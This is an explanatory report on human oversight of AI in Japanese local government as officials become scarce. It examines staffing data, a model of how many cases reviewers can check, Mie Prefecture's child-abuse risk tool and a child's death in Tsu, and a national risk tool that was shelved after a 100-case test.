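# Human oversight of government AI where officials are becoming scarce: Japan and other ageing societies

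## Oversight and the shrinking municipal workforce

Human oversight of an AI system means that people can understand, check, correct and stop what the system does, and that someone answers for the result. Governments that bring AI into public services usually promise this oversight. It is hard to provide in ageing societies, where officials often turn to AI because they expect too few colleagues to do the work, and those same colleagues must then check the AI. Japan, South Korea, Poland and Italy have all met versions of this problem, in fields including child protection, welfare, job centres and water pipes.

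Japan publishes detailed figures on its local officials, so it is a good place to test whether they are becoming scarce. Its local government has two levels, with 47 prefectures above some 1,700 municipalities. These cities, towns and villages keep resident records, collect local taxes, pay public assistance and maintain roads and pipes. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省, the internal affairs ministry for short) oversees both levels and advises them on AI.

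*AIの利活用を含む自治体DXについて* (石川 2026), written by a ministry official, summarises that advice. Staff should take a course before they use generative AI. They should check that its output is accurate enough for the purpose, correct anything discriminatory or unlawful, and report incidents to the section in charge of information policy. Each local government should name a responsible person, possibly a chief AI officer. For some uses, such as translation into foreign languages, the ministry lets offices show the output with a warning that it may contain errors. The summary does not specify staff hours or posts for any of these duties.

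### Three jobs under one name

Oversight capacity is the time, skill, information and authority an organisation has for human oversight. People use "oversight" for at least three jobs: reviewing cases, monitoring systems and supervising contractors. How much time, skill, information and authority an organisation needs depends on the job.

In case review, an official checks a single AI output before or after it takes effect. For example, a caseworker compares an AI summary of an interview with her own notes, or a tax clerk rechecks a house that an image-recognition system has marked as altered. Reviewers usually run short of time first, because the work grows with every case. They also need to know the underlying job, since a reviewer who could not have reached the answer without the machine has little to compare it with. Finally, they need the case file, preferably with the grounds for the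 output, and the authority to overrule the system, without which they may have to let through errors they have spotted.

System monitoring tracks how an AI system performs over many cases, using samples, logs, error rates and complaints. The staff time it takes barely depends on the number of cases, because an office can learn about as much from a random sample of a few hundred decisions whether the system has made 6,000 or 60,000. But the office needs a record of how cases turned out, the power to suspend the system, and someone who can work with data. However skilled the staff are, monitoring can show that two decisions in a hundred are wrong without identifying which two, so it does not by itself help a resident whose benefit has just stopped.

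When a municipality buys AI from a company, someone must also supervise the contractor by writing the specification, testing the product before accepting it, and tracking the changes the company makes later. The municipality's access to information and its authority over the contractor come largely from the contract. If the contract doesn't require logs, test results and notice of updates, the municipality may have no right to them, and it can demand a correction only if the terms allow it. This work takes both technical and legal skill, which even a well-staffed municipality can lack.

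That last situation already occurs in road repair. *持続可能な地方行財政のあり方に関する研究会 報告書* (2025), a report by a study group at Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) on how local government can keep going as the population falls, describes what happens when engineers are missing. General administrative staff write the specification for the contractor, and in some municipalities they cannot judge whether it is right, which extra hours would not help much.

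### Where staff numbers are falling and where they are not

The number of local officials in Japan fell for two decades and then levelled off. According to 総務省's *令和７年 地方公共団体定員管理調査結果* (2026), the ministry's annual staffing survey, local governments employed 3,282,492 people at the peak in 1994 and 2,809,298 on 1 April 2025, a drop of 14 per cent. The total has risen by about 72,000 since its low point in 2018, and the ministry describes the trend since 2017 as flat or slightly upward.

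These totals are a poor guide to who could check an AI system, because they include teachers, police officers and hospital nurses. The municipal total also jumped by 118,408 in 2017, when Japan's largest cities took over teaching posts from the prefectures. A better measure is the number of municipal staff in general administration, which excludes schools, fire services, hospitals and utilities. It fell by 16 per cent, from 850,266 in 1994 to 711,463 in 2025. Part of that fall is due to a reclassification in 2001, when the ministry moved about 23,000 long-term care insurance staff to another category. Without that change, the fall would be nearer 14 per cent.

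In the year to April 2025, Japan's municipal general administration workforce grew by 2,042 people. Ordinary cities gained 1,330 and Tokyo's special wards 750, while towns and villages lost 75, or 0.1 per cent. Municipal offices are therefore not shrinking overall, though individual villages may well be losing staff.

The flat headcount offers limited reassurance, partly because it includes people who would otherwise have left. Japan began raising the retirement age for local officials in stages from fiscal 2023, and as 総務省's *令和６年地方公共団体定員管理調査結果の概要* (2024) explains, nobody reached regular retirement at the end of that year. Headcount then rose by 10,153. Part of the earlier increase came from pandemic posts and a tidying-up of temporary appointments. The survey also leaves out most part-time and temporary staff, so it cannot show how much work has moved to them. The cut looks a little different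 relative to population, with 264 local officials for every 10,000 residents in 1994 and 226 in 2025, slightly more than in 2024.

Staffing trends differ sharply by occupation. Municipal waterworks had 59,920 staff in 1994 and 34,112 in 2025, a loss of 43 per cent, according to 総務省. Outsourcing and mergers between utilities may account for some of this. Welfare staffing, by contrast, is growing. In the latest year, local governments added 480 social welfare officers, an increase of 5.5 per cent, and 172 caseworkers for public assistance. The ministry attributes much of the growth in welfare to the strengthening of child guidance centres, which handle suspected child abuse. A shortage of reviewers in child protection would therefore have to be a shortage of experienced ones, which a headcount does not measure.

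Specialists are already in short supply, according to a 2025 study group report from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省). Local governments are especially short of engineers, public health nurses and digital staff. Even prefectures outside the big urban areas fail to fill the technical posts they advertise. Digital skills are also unevenly spread, with about 60 per cent of the country's IT engineers in the Tokyo region.

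The shortage of digital staff bears most directly on AI. According to 石川, 180 municipalities with 50,000 residents or fewer have one person working on digital services and information systems, and nine have none. Together they make up about 15 per cent of municipalities of that size. Where there is one person, they would normally monitor systems and supervise the technical side of contractors' work, as well as deal with passwords, broken printers and the replacement of the main software.

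Experience is harder to count, and the best available evidence is a ministry survey of 1,744 local governments. Its preliminary results appear in 日本時事新聞's article on workplace training, *自治体のOJT、「機能している」は2割* (2026). Of the local governments whose staff learn on the job from colleagues, 19.5 per cent thought that this training was working and 35.3 per cent did not know. Many local governments have also widened their recruitment, for example to people in mid-career, and 81 per cent of those give all new recruits the same training. These are self-assessments, and "working" is vague. Still, case review depends on people who know the job well, and only about one in five of the local governments that use on-the-job training think it is working.

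### The case for a shortage around 2040

The ages of local officials are a stronger argument that they will become scarce. Japan's second baby boomers, born in the early 1970s, are the largest group among them and will retire by about 2040. By then, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the age group in its early twenties will be about a third as large. The study group fears that the shortage of specialists will then spread to general administrative staff.

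The ratio compares about 2.1 million births in 1973 with 730,000 in 2023, using the chart that 石川 reproduces. It is slightly premature, since a child born in 2023 turns 20 in 2043. But births have since fallen further, to about 690,000 in 2024, a level that demographers in 2017 had not expected until around 2046.

A comparison of age groups is not a staffing forecast, because municipalities can hire people in their forties, keep older staff on, or recruit a larger share of each year's graduates. A more specific figure, which has the general staff of towns with under 10,000 residents falling from 62 to 47, also needs caution. Its origin in a ministry document is unconfirmed, and the slides in which 石川 sets out the ministry's case for 2040 do not include it. The worked example below uses it only as an assumption.

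Small municipalities will become more common. In January 2024, 532 of Japan's 1,741 municipalities (roughly 31 per cent) had 10,000 residents or fewer. The ministry expects the share below 10,000 to pass 40 per cent by 2050. By then, the national population is projected to fall from about 124 million in 2024 to 105 million, and the share of people aged 15 to 64 from 59.5 per cent in 2020 to 52.9 per cent.

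Municipal work can grow even as the population shrinks. The number of people with a certified need for long-term care rose from 2.56 million in 2001 to 6.94 million in 2023, and each certification involves a home visit, a doctor's opinion and a panel. The study group at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) also lists newer duties, including support for children who care for relatives, help for isolated older people and plans for cutting carbon emissions. Under a 2018 ministry proposal to run municipalities with half the staff, the remaining officials would have to meet this growing demand.

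Across the whole labour market, however, Japan could have some 4.4 million more clerical workers in 2040 than it needs, according to an economy ministry estimate that 総務省 reproduced in papers for its AI study group in July 2026. The consultant 野石 (2026) reports in *2040年、事務職は437万人余り、AI人材は339万人足りない* that the same estimate includes a shortage of 3.39 million people able to put AI and robots to use, with demand at 7.82 million and supply at 4.43 million.

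If that is roughly right, a town in 2040 will find it easier to hire clerks than people who understand the software those clerks use. Surplus clerks could potentially review cases. But the surplus exists only because the economists assume that AI takes over clerical work. They put demand for clerks at 15.3 million without generative AI and at 10.4 million in their standard case. The spare workers would also be in the wrong places. According to 野石, the Tokyo region would have 1.93 million too many workers across all occupations, while Tohoku in the north-east would be short of 530,000 and Hokkaido of 410,000. People who can work with AI would be scarce almost everywhere, including Tokyo.

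The internal affairs ministry is revising the benchmark that cities and towns use to compare their staffing with that of similar places, and Abiko, a city in Chiba Prefecture, has replaced a plan to cut staff with a plan to add more (日本時事新聞, *自治体職員数の物差し「定員モデル」、総務省研究会が改定議論*, 2026). A government advisory council is discussing whether prefectures should analyse which municipal tasks are sustainable, and whether some tasks should move to the state (春夏冬, *地方制度調査会、国と自治体の役割分担を審議*, 2026). An interim report is due around January 2027.

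### Recruitment in 2026

The scarcity of officials is now easiest to see in recruitment. Japan's local civil service examinations in fiscal 2024 drew about 4.1 candidates for each successful one, the lowest ratio in 30 years, according to the Korean journalist 김 (2026), who draws on Japanese broadcasting and ministry data in *공무원 안 할래요”…취업률 98% 日 청년들, 지방공무원 외면 현상 ‘심각’*. Young people have other options, as 98 per cent of March 2026 university graduates found work, and private firms often pay more and set no examination on law and general knowledge.

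Recruitment is hardest in small towns. Kushimoto, in Wakayama Prefecture, hires between two and five general administrators a year, and the number of applicants fell from 61 in 2019 to eight in 2024. In neighbouring Nachikatsuura, it fell from 138 in 2009 to nine in 2024. 이 (2026), in *지원자 0명인 곳도 있다"…日 대도시조차 '공무원 부족' 비상*, cites a report in the Nikkei newspaper that recruitment is getting harder even in the designated cities, Japan's largest municipalities.

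Yet part of the collapse is reversible. Kushimoto added a second examination date in 2026 and raised its age limit from 35 to 45. In June, 45 people applied, enough to fill the posts. Nachikatsuura replaced its general-knowledge paper with an aptitude test that private employers use, let candidates sit it online, and drew 24 applicants, some from as far away as Hokkaido. Kobe now takes experienced recruits up to the age of 61. Two small towns are weak evidence about the whole country, and a town that hires from further afield may be taking staff from another town. Still, their results show that the number of applicants depends on the employer's rules as well as on the birth rate. Neither town's changes would bring in an engineer or a data specialist if none wanted to move there.

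Current officials are also under strain. 김 cites a figure of 48,971 local officials, about 1.5 per cent of the workforce, who took a month or more of mental health leave in fiscal 2024. A headcount on 1 April includes anyone on such leave, so it overstates the hours an office can use.

### How much AI there is to oversee

As of October 2025, 74 per cent of Japan's local governments were using AI in some form, according to internal affairs ministry figures cited in Jiji Press' *Japan Weighing AI Agents for Understaffed Local Govts* (2026). The ministry's survey counted 1,322 of 1,788 prefectures and municipalities, including 48 whose only tool was robotic process automation, software that repeats fixed steps on a computer without learning or judgement. Without those 48, the share is 71 per cent. No newer national figure had replaced the 74 per cent by August 2026, when 石川 still relied on the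 October 2025 survey.

Generative AI is spreading fastest. By October 2025, all 47 prefectures and all 20 designated cities had adopted it. So had 46 per cent of the remaining municipalities, up from 30 per cent ten months earlier and 9 per cent at the end of 2023. Most of the uses are modest. Bodies that were using or testing it most often reported drafting greetings and speeches, summarising minutes and preparing answers for assembly questions. A mistake in a mayor's speech is embarrassing, but the official who asked for the draft will normally read it before anyone else does, so review takes little extra work. Oversight is harder for systems that sort, rank or decide about residents, and the adoption rate does not show how many of those there are.

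Written rules still lag behind the use of generative AI, but the gap has narrowed. In the ministry's October 2025 survey (総務省), 853 local governments had staff guidelines on generative AI, 198 were writing them and 737 had none, down from 1,004 ten months earlier. The ministry's model text includes a duty to check output and a form for reporting incidents. A municipality that adopts it gains a rule for case review and a limited form of system monitoring, but still has to find the staff time for both.

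### What a fixed number of hours can cover

For case review, those hours set a ceiling on how much of an AI system's output officials can look at. The share they can reach, or coverage, is:

**coverage = (staff hours for checking × 60 ÷ minutes per check) ÷ number of AI-handled cases**

In an invented municipality, an AI handles 6,000 cases a year and staff have 360 hours to check them. A proper check takes 15 minutes, so they can check 1,440 cases (360 × 60 ÷ 15), or 24 per cent. If the AI is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, it makes 120 errors a year, and staff who choose cases at random will see about 29 of them. Experiments on people who check machine advice give reason to doubt that staff would recognise every error they see. If they recognise half, they will find about 14.

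If the hours shrink by about a quarter, in the proportion 62 to 47, the staff have 273 hours. They make about 1,090 checks, which cover 18 per cent of cases, and find about 11 errors. That is three or four fewer than at full strength, when more than 100 errors already went unnoticed. In this example, the decline in staff makes a weak safeguard somewhat weaker. Finding most of the errors would require changing something other than staff hours.

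| Invented scenario | Checks | Coverage | Errors made | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,440 | 24% | 120 | 14 | 106 |
| Hours fall in proportion 62 to 47 | 1,092 | 18% | 120 | 11 | 109 |
| Checks go to risky cases, which contain 60% of errors | 1,440 | 24% | 120 | 36 | 84 |
| AI errs in 0.5% of cases | 1,440 | 24% | 30 | 4 | 26 |
| AI frees 300 more hours for checking | 2,640 | 44% | 120 | 26 | 94 |

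Directing checks to risky cases helps because errors are seldom spread evenly. If staff can identify a quarter of the cases that contains 60 per cent of the mistakes, they will find 2.4 times as many mistakes as they would by spending the same hours on a random quarter. The gain depends on how well they can tell which cases are risky. If the AI ranks the cases, the mistakes it makes confidently will be among the cases that nobody checks, so a prudent office would reserve some checks for a random sample.

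If a more accurate AI lowers the error rate to 0.5 per cent, residents suffer 26 undetected errors instead of 106. Staff also find only four errors instead of 14, which could look like less careful checking. Their work becomes duller, because on average only one file in 200 contains an error, and a person who has read 199 correct files in a row may not read the next one closely. If their detection rate drops as a result, some of the gain disappears, but not much in this example, since only 30 errors would remain even if they caught none.

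Shortening checks is tempting because a manager can do it by memo. Cutting each check from 15 minutes to five would triple coverage to 72 per cent, but staff would find more errors than before only if they still recognised more than one in six of the errors in the cases they checked. Coverage figures are therefore of little use unless the office also reports the minutes per check and some test of what reviewers catch.

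The same 1,440 checks are more useful for monitoring the system, provided that staff choose the cases at random. If they find 14 errors, they can estimate the system's detectable error rate at around 1 per cent, with a margin of about half a point either way. The true rate is double that, because staff miss half the errors in the cases they check, and they can correct for this only if someone has measured how many they miss. If the AI's error rate doubled after an update, they would expect to find 29 errors instead of 14, a large enough rise to signal a problem. A village with 200 cases a year could check every one, find two errors one year and four the next, and still be unable to tell whether the system had got worse or the increase was due to chance. Pooling results with other villages would help it more than adding another reviewer.

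Whether AI frees time for its own oversight is partly an empirical question. The ministry's survey includes some large savings. 石川 reports that in one municipality of 39,000 people, software that reads forms saved 1,200 hours a year in matching tax payments to accounts, 60 per cent of the time the task used to take. If the invented municipality saved as much and gave a quarter of it to checking, its staff would cover 44 per cent of cases. The ministry chose its examples to show what AI can do, so their savings are probably well above average. But municipalities still have plenty of routine work on which AI could save time. According to an analysis of the city of Izumiotsu in the papers from 総務省, staff in an insurance and pensions section must receive the application, enter the data, confirm it and prepare the forms before the section can decide on a benefit.

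Staff will spend saved time on checking only if a manager assigns them to it, and other work also needs that time. 石川 writes in the slides that freed staff should move to planning work and face-to-face advice for residents.

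## Child protection in Mie Prefecture and a shelved national AI tool

Child guidance centres (児童相談所) decide whether a child who may be suffering abuse can stay at home. Prefectures run most of them, and some large cities have their own. When a nursery, hospital or police station reports a suspicion, the centre investigates and can take the child into temporary custody on its own authority, in principle for up to two months. *児童虐待評価AIをめぐる報道を振り返っておく* (岸本 and 工藤, 2025), an Osaka University review of press coverage, cites 214,843 abuse cases in fiscal 2022 and 29,860 uses of custody. Staff can do serious harm by leaving a child in danger or by separating a family that only needed help. The centres have been hiring, so a falling headcount is unlikely to explain any difficulty their officials have in overseeing an AI system.

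### How Mie's system worked

Mie Prefecture, in central Japan, has 1.7 million residents and six child guidance centres. Two babies died of abuse there in 2012, and the reviews that followed called for staff to get better at judging danger. *三重県におけるAIを活用した児童虐待支援システムの導入について*, a set of slides from 三重県児童相談センター, the office that coordinated the centres until 2024, lists the principles the prefecture adopted before it designed any tool. The child's safety would come before good relations with the parents. Staff would act without waiting for certainty, because taking a child into custody unnecessarily was a smaller mistake than letting a child die. They would also focus more on whether the parents could keep the child safe than on proving who had caused an injury.

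From fiscal 2014, staff used two checklists, one with six items for deciding whether to go out to a child at once and one with 15 for deciding on custody. The second list includes bruises or wounds above the neck or on the abdomen, suspected sexual abuse, and losing contact with the parent or child while the centre is still working with the family. The prefecture analysed about 6,000 records of the answers and found that repeat reports of abuse were more common where there had been an earlier report, the parents were young, or the injuries were above the neck. Repeat reports were less common after custody, although a comparison of past cases cannot prove that custody was the reason.

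Researchers at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, a public research body, built the AI from these records. Two centres began trying it in July 2019, and all of Mie's centres had it from July 2020. One of the researchers founded AiCAN, the company that supplies it.

Staff carry a tablet on visits and enter the checklist answers, notes and photographs of injuries. The software compares the answers with past cases. According to 岸本 and 工藤, it then estimates how severe the abuse is, how likely it is to recur, whether the child needs custody and how many days the case will take to close.

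One of these figures, the protection rate (保護率), later became notorious. It is the share of past cases with similar answers in which the centres took the child into custody. A rate of 39 per cent means that staff removed the child in about four out of ten such cases. It is not the probability that the child will come to harm, and Mie set no level above which staff had to act. The rate also reflects the centres' past habits. If staff used to leave a certain kind of case too long, its rate will be low.

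AiCAN's *児童虐待対応における AI利用に関する調査研究 事業報告書* (2021), a study for the health ministry, includes a similar caution from its expert panel. Members said that Mie used the AI to help it see and question its own past tendencies, and did not treat the output as the right answer. To use the AI this way, an official has to know the work well enough to say why a child differs from children in earlier cases.

At the launch, the prefecture promised faster work. In the best case from the trial, the time from receiving a report to finishing the first response fell from about 26 hours to about 10. Managers could see photographs from the field without waiting for the caseworker to return, and interviewers could focus on the unanswered items that would change the score most. The best case is weak evidence of the average saving, and much of the saving may have come from the photographs and the chat function, which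 would have helped without any AI.

### The death in Tsu

A four-year-old girl died in Tsu, the prefectural capital, on 26 May 2023. The fullest account is the *報告書［2023年津事例］* (2024) of Mie's review committee on child abuse deaths (三重県児童虐待死亡事例等検証委員会). Her mother had received no medical care during the pregnancy and left her at a hospital's baby hatch soon after her birth in February 2019. The local centre had known the girl almost since then. She spent about two years in residential care for infants before her mother took her home on 27 March 2021. The centre closed the case the same day, although national guidance calls for about six months of gradual withdrawal.

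On 8 February 2022 the girl's nursery reported bruises on her cheeks and ears. She had told staff that her mother had hurt her. Officials from the centre visited the home, spoke to the mother at the front door and decided not to take the girl into custody. They thought the bruises were too slight to establish abuse, and the mother seemed willing to accept guidance, according to the press reports that 岸本 and 工藤 collected.

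The AI played no part in that decision. According to 岸本 and 工藤, staff ran the case through the system the following day, and it returned a protection rate of 39 per cent. The review committee checked the app's log-in records and found no sign that the caseworker or their superiors had looked at the AI's result on the day they decided. Staff used their tablets mainly to share photographs and notes.

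Results normally took until the next day, so they could not inform decisions made the same day. The committee attributed the delay to how the system was run. AiCAN replied in April 2024 that its software displays results immediately. Both statements could be true if the prefecture's own procedures caused the delay, but neither the committee nor the company has said so explicitly.

Much of the press coverage in 2023 suggested that staff had left the girl at home because of the 39 per cent figure, though they had made that decision the day before. It is less clear whether the figure reassured anyone afterwards. The head of the centre later testified that it had felt about right to a specialist, and staff have little reason to reopen a case when a figure matches their decision. But there is no evidence that anyone relied on it in the following months.

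In those months the mother told the centre by phone that she had lost confidence in her ability to raise the girl. The centre and the city planned a home visit, but it was put off. The caseworker moved to another post at the end of March 2022, and the plan lapsed. From May the centre relied on a contractor that visited the nursery every few months and reported back. The girl stopped attending the nursery altogether on 11 July.

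The nursery asked the centre to visit the home in August and raised its concern again in December. The centre telephoned the mother in December, but she did not answer. It also checked that the girl's eldest sister was going to school. A nursery teacher visited the home in late January 2023 and saw the girl playing, but nobody from the centre went. On 17 May, the centre noted that the girl had been out of sight for about ten months. Eight days later, her mother called an ambulance. Police arrested the mother in June 2023, and the criminal court found in March 2024 that there had been continuing abuse.

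The AI's score stayed at 39 per cent throughout and was more than a year old when the girl died, because the centre had not met the family and so entered nothing new. The long gap in contact was itself new information, and it closely matches one of Mie's own 15 items, the loss of contact with a parent or child. But nobody entered it, so the software could not take it into account. A date field and an automatic reminder would have been enough to flag a child whom the centre had not seen for months.

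### What the reviewers blamed

The committee consisted of a law professor, a lawyer, a child psychiatrist, a supervisor of school social workers and the head of a charity that supports mothers. It met 15 times and traced the failure mainly to how people had assessed the family and passed the case on.

The committee found that officials had gone to the mother first, when they should have gone to see the child, and had trusted her cooperative manner too much. Her history had led them to expect someone quite different, and the committee thought this contrast had made them more inclined than usual to see the situation as normal. They had ticked "no" on the risk assessment sheet for items they had not checked. They also did not adequately explain why they had not taken the child into custody.

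Those ticks also matter for the AI's protection rate, which depends on the answers on the same sheet. If staff entered the answers as they stood, the 39 per cent was based partly on things nobody had looked into. Even an experienced reviewer who didn't know that would have had little chance of spotting the problem.

The sheet did not include other warning signs. The nursery weighed the girl during the periods when she attended, and over about a year she gained almost no weight. On a growth chart she moved from the heavy side of normal to the thin side. Nobody recognised this as a possible sign of neglect, and the nursery, the city and the centre did not discuss it.

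The committee connected staff transfers to two failures. The centre and the city held no handover meeting when the girl went home in March 2021, and the committee suspected this was partly because of the rush of work at the end of the fiscal year, when transfers take place. It also criticised the centre for not trying to see her in the five months from December 2022. It thought this happened because caseworkers were new to the job after a transfer and had too little training and support. The city, meanwhile, left the matter to the centre.

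The committee's findings discuss the AI in one short passage. The committee concluded that staff had barely used it and that, with more data, better software and training, it could become a valuable tool. The evidence for this is thin. The committee did not test how accurate the scores were, and 岸本 and 工藤 could identify no AI specialist among its members. Even if it had arrived on time, a protection rate of 39 per cent would not have clearly supported taking the child into custody. It might have prompted an experienced supervisor to ask what had happened in the four out of ten similar cases where staff did remove the child, but a newcomer could as easily have been reassured that staff had not done so in the other six.

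岸本 and 工藤 argue that the AI became a scapegoat and drew attention away from the people who made the decision. That seems a fair criticism of the coverage. The officials had the authority to overrule the AI but no need to. They lacked a timely result and reliable information about the child, and later they lacked the experience to see that her absence was dangerous.

### The national tool and its 100-case test

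The national government was working on a similar tool while Mie's was in use. In March 2019, after a series of abuse cases, ministers resolved to speed up the development of AI that could help centres judge urgency. Work on the tool began in fiscal 2021 and later came under the Children and Families Agency (こども家庭庁). The project cost about 1 billion yen over several years, including specifications, prototypes and testing. AiCAN had drafted a specification for such a tool in 2021, but says it had no part in the system the agency developed.

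Developers trained the tool on about 5,000 records of abuse. Staff had to answer 91 items, such as whether the child had an injury, where it was and how the parents behaved. The tool then produced scores from 0 to 100, including one for the need for custody and one for the risk of recurrence. A prototype was nearly complete by March 2024.

Centres in ten local governments then tried the tool on 100 of their own past cases. Senior staff who reviewed the custody scores thought they were too low in 41 cases and too high in 13. In another eight, the tool gave a range too wide to be useful. The Yomiuri newspaper's headline reported these 62 doubtful results as errors in 60 per cent of cases.

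"Error" is a strong word here, because the senior staff gave their impression of each score and the test did not compare the scores with what later happened to the children. The staff can be wrong too, and since these were past cases, some may already have known how they ended. The head of the centre in Tsu applied much the same standard when he judged that 39 per cent felt about right. An experienced official's agreement with a score is useful, but it does not show that either the official or the tool was correct.

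Even so, the pattern was worrying, because the managers judged scores too low about three times as often as too high, and some serious cases received strikingly low scores. If the managers were right, the tool tended to understate danger. The sample was small, with an average of ten cases for each local government, but a very different result in a larger test seems unlikely, since the usual margin of error for 62 doubtful cases in 100 is about ten percentage points either way.

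Much of the problem was that staff could not enter important details. People at the agency quoted in the press said the 91 items left out important signs such as weight loss. The items also recorded only whether a sign was present, so a small bruise and a large one could produce the same answer, although the difference might decide the case. Experts who reviewed the tool saw no easy fix, because yes-or-no answers carried too little information and adding more items would have made the form too long to complete in an emergency.

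The missing weight data matter especially because of the death in Tsu, where people had overlooked a child's failure to gain weight. The national tool had no place to record weight, so it could not alert users to a sign they were likely to miss.

News of the decision to hold back the tool broke on 3 March 2025, but the agency had already explained it in papers for an advisory panel in late December 2024. The agency concluded that centres would probably not use the tool, that its accuracy was insufficient on its own, and that it could lead staff to make wrong decisions. It called the decision a postponement.

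Most of the money was lost, but the test worked as a form of system monitoring before launch. Experienced people across ten local governments had enough time, information and authority to stop a product that was nearly finished. 岸本 and 工藤 think stopping a project is unusually hard for Japanese government bodies because it can damage the career of the person in charge. They propose setting the conditions for stopping before the work begins. If the agency had fixed a pass mark before it built the prototype, it might have tested a cruder version sooner and spent less.

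### More caseworkers and less experience

The kind of managers who judged those 100 scores are in short supply. The best national evidence comes from AiCAN's survey of December 2020. It sent 34 questions online to all 220 child guidance centres, and 162 (74 per cent) replied. AiCAN sells AI to such centres and had an interest in the answers, so it collected them anonymously. The spread of caseloads among the centres that replied was close to the national one.

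About half the staff had less than three years' experience. Official figures for April 2020 support this, with 23 per cent of child welfare officers (児童福祉司, the centres' main caseworkers) in their first year, another 28 per cent in their second or third, and only 13 per cent with ten years or more. The busiest centres tended to have the least experienced staff. At large urban offices, typically about 30 per cent of staff were in their first year, and in a few offices more than 60 per cent were.

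Training suffers as a result. Nearly one centre in five assigned no specific trainer to newcomers. Among the centres that did assign trainers, 48 per cent sometimes used people with only two to five years in the job, and about a tenth sometimes gave one trainer five or more trainees at once.

The same shortage affects the data that an AI would use. Almost every centre filled in a risk assessment sheet when deciding on custody, but of those that did, only 13 per cent held regular training to keep different people's answers consistent. Two officials could therefore give the same child different scores. What happened to the child also did not always match the assessment. Two thirds of the centres recalled cases in which the sheet indicated custody but they could not carry it out, for example because the child refused. More than half had taken a child into custody when the sheet did not indicate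 it.

Many centres cited job rotation when asked what made training hardest. Japanese local governments hire many of their staff as generalists and move them between departments every few years. In AiCAN's compilation of the free-text answers, *全国調査自由記述回答一覧*, one centre says it rotates staff about every three years and loses them just as they become used to the job. In one city, most staff leave after three to five years for other work, such as public assistance in the ward offices. Another centre wrote that capable mid-career staff transfer out and never return.

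Rotation can benefit staff. One centre wanted its younger staff to gain experience of other fields of administration. Others described exhaustion, sick leave and resignations among people who had never asked for the work, and who may be relieved to transfer. But a fixed rotation limits how much experience staff can build up. If a centre's size stays constant and everyone leaves after exactly five years, 60 per cent of the staff at any moment will have been there for less than three years. With four-year postings the share is 75 per cent, and with ten-year postings it is 30 per cent.

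Hiring also dilutes experience. If a centre with ten experienced officials and ten newcomers hires ten more newcomers, their share rises from half to two thirds, and each experienced official has two people to teach instead of one. If the recruits stay, the problem goes away within a few years. But under a short rotation, they leave before they can train the next group, and the centre remains inexperienced however many people it hires.

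In April 2025, 65 per cent of Mie's child welfare officers had less than three years' experience and 81 per cent had less than five, according to Mie Prefecture's *児童相談所の状況* (2026). The prefecture attributes this to rapid recruitment under a national plan to strengthen child guidance centres. In fiscal 2022 it had created the 87 posts the plan required but could not fill them all. Its abuse caseload fell by 5 per cent in fiscal 2024, to 2,051.

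Welfare staffing is growing nationally too, so staff have more hours for checking. But a large and possibly growing share of those hours comes from people still learning to recognise a dangerous case.

### Help for novices, and who can tell when it is wrong

Supporters of these tools want them mainly because officials are inexperienced. AiCAN argues that no official can learn every pattern. The risk assessment tool that centres and municipalities share has 27 items, each with at least five indicators. Even 20 indicators with three possible answers each (yes, no or unknown) give 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, combinations, but centres handled fewer than 200,000 cases in fiscal 2019. Software can find earlier cases that are similar but not identical. It can also keep some of experienced officials' knowledge available after they move on.

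A beginner preparing for a visit could enter provisional answers into the software and watch how the score changes, to learn which facts to establish first. Fatigue after a night call does not affect the software, and its score might make her reconsider a conclusion she had reached too quickly. Some of the centres that AiCAN surveyed hoped for this kind of help. One wrote that it could no longer be sure of always having someone on duty who could judge custody well, and that it would need another source of guidance if it could not find such people.

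Other centres expected the opposite effect, fearing that inexperienced colleagues would take a statistical result as correct and leave a child in danger because the computer rated the case as minor. Several thought that staff who could rely on a score would stop forming their own view and never acquire the judgement they lacked. This second worry is about deskilling, although beginners would fail to gain the skill rather than lose it. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite conflicting evidence, give the first worry some support.

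The AI works from one person's interpretation of what they saw, as entered on the form. A newcomer who does not recognise a mark as suspicious will enter "no", receive a lower score and feel that she was right. The AI cannot make up for her inexperience because its score depends on her judgement. A senior colleague who visits the family may notice what is missing from the form, but the centre is short of senior staff.

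Officials who can formally overrule the AI may also become afraid to do so. Several centres worried about leaving a child at home against the AI's advice and the case ending badly. One expected that after a single such case, everyone would have to follow the AI. AiCAN itself warned that the tool could not replace staff judgement. Officials notice things in a child's face and voice that are never recorded as data, and they have to explain to parents why they are taking a child away, which they cannot do by citing a percentage.

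Supporters are right that beginners need help, and a centre with few experienced staff would not become safer simply by rejecting the software. But the danger depends largely on how the centre uses the score. One respondent suggested paying most attention to cases where staff saw little need for custody and the AI's assessment differed. A centre could build on this by requiring staff to call in a second, experienced official whenever the score is high, and never to cancel a visit or close a case because the score is low.

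If the managers in the national test were right, such a rule would have turned the 13 overestimates into some unnecessary discussions. The 41 underestimates would have neither helped nor done direct harm. The rule would also take far less of the senior staff's time than checking every score. It would fail if beginners came to treat the absence of an alarm as a sign that a child was safe, so the centre would still need someone experienced to check a random sample of the low scores.

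### What Mie and the agency changed

Mie's first reforms concerned seeing children in person. The prefecture now requires its centres or partner organisations to carry out face-to-face safety checks on every child the centres are involved with. Staff must reassess the risk when circumstances change, for example when a child stops attending nursery without a clear reason. The city of Tsu began collecting reports on the children it follows about every three months, in principle from people who have met the children in person. These rules would have applied to the girl's case, and a fairly new caseworker can follow them, but a visit takes much longer than checking a risk score.

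The prefecture kept the AI and told staff to check its risk assessment. This instruction addresses the committee's complaint that nobody had looked at it, but not what a newcomer should do with a figure such as 39 per cent.

Mie Prefecture also reorganised its centres, created a team that can reinforce any of them, and gave new staff a designated trainer and checklists. In fiscal 2024, 33 people received this on-the-job training. The programme for first-year staff also included a session on operating the centres' software, which 24 people attended, but AI does not appear in the title or description of any of the main courses on the prefecture's list. Knowing how to operate the software is useful, but staff who oversee the system also need to know what the protection rate measures and how an unchecked item can distort it.

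The Children and Families Agency changed the task it wanted AI to do. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 included money for a national tool that transcribes and summarises interviews and telephone calls, to reduce the time staff spend on records. A new caseworker can oversee this more easily than a risk score, because she was in the conversation and can notice if the summary leaves out what the child said, provided she rereads it while her memory is fresh. A beginner may still not realise that an omitted remark was important, but she no longer has to judge a prediction that only a veteran could dispute.

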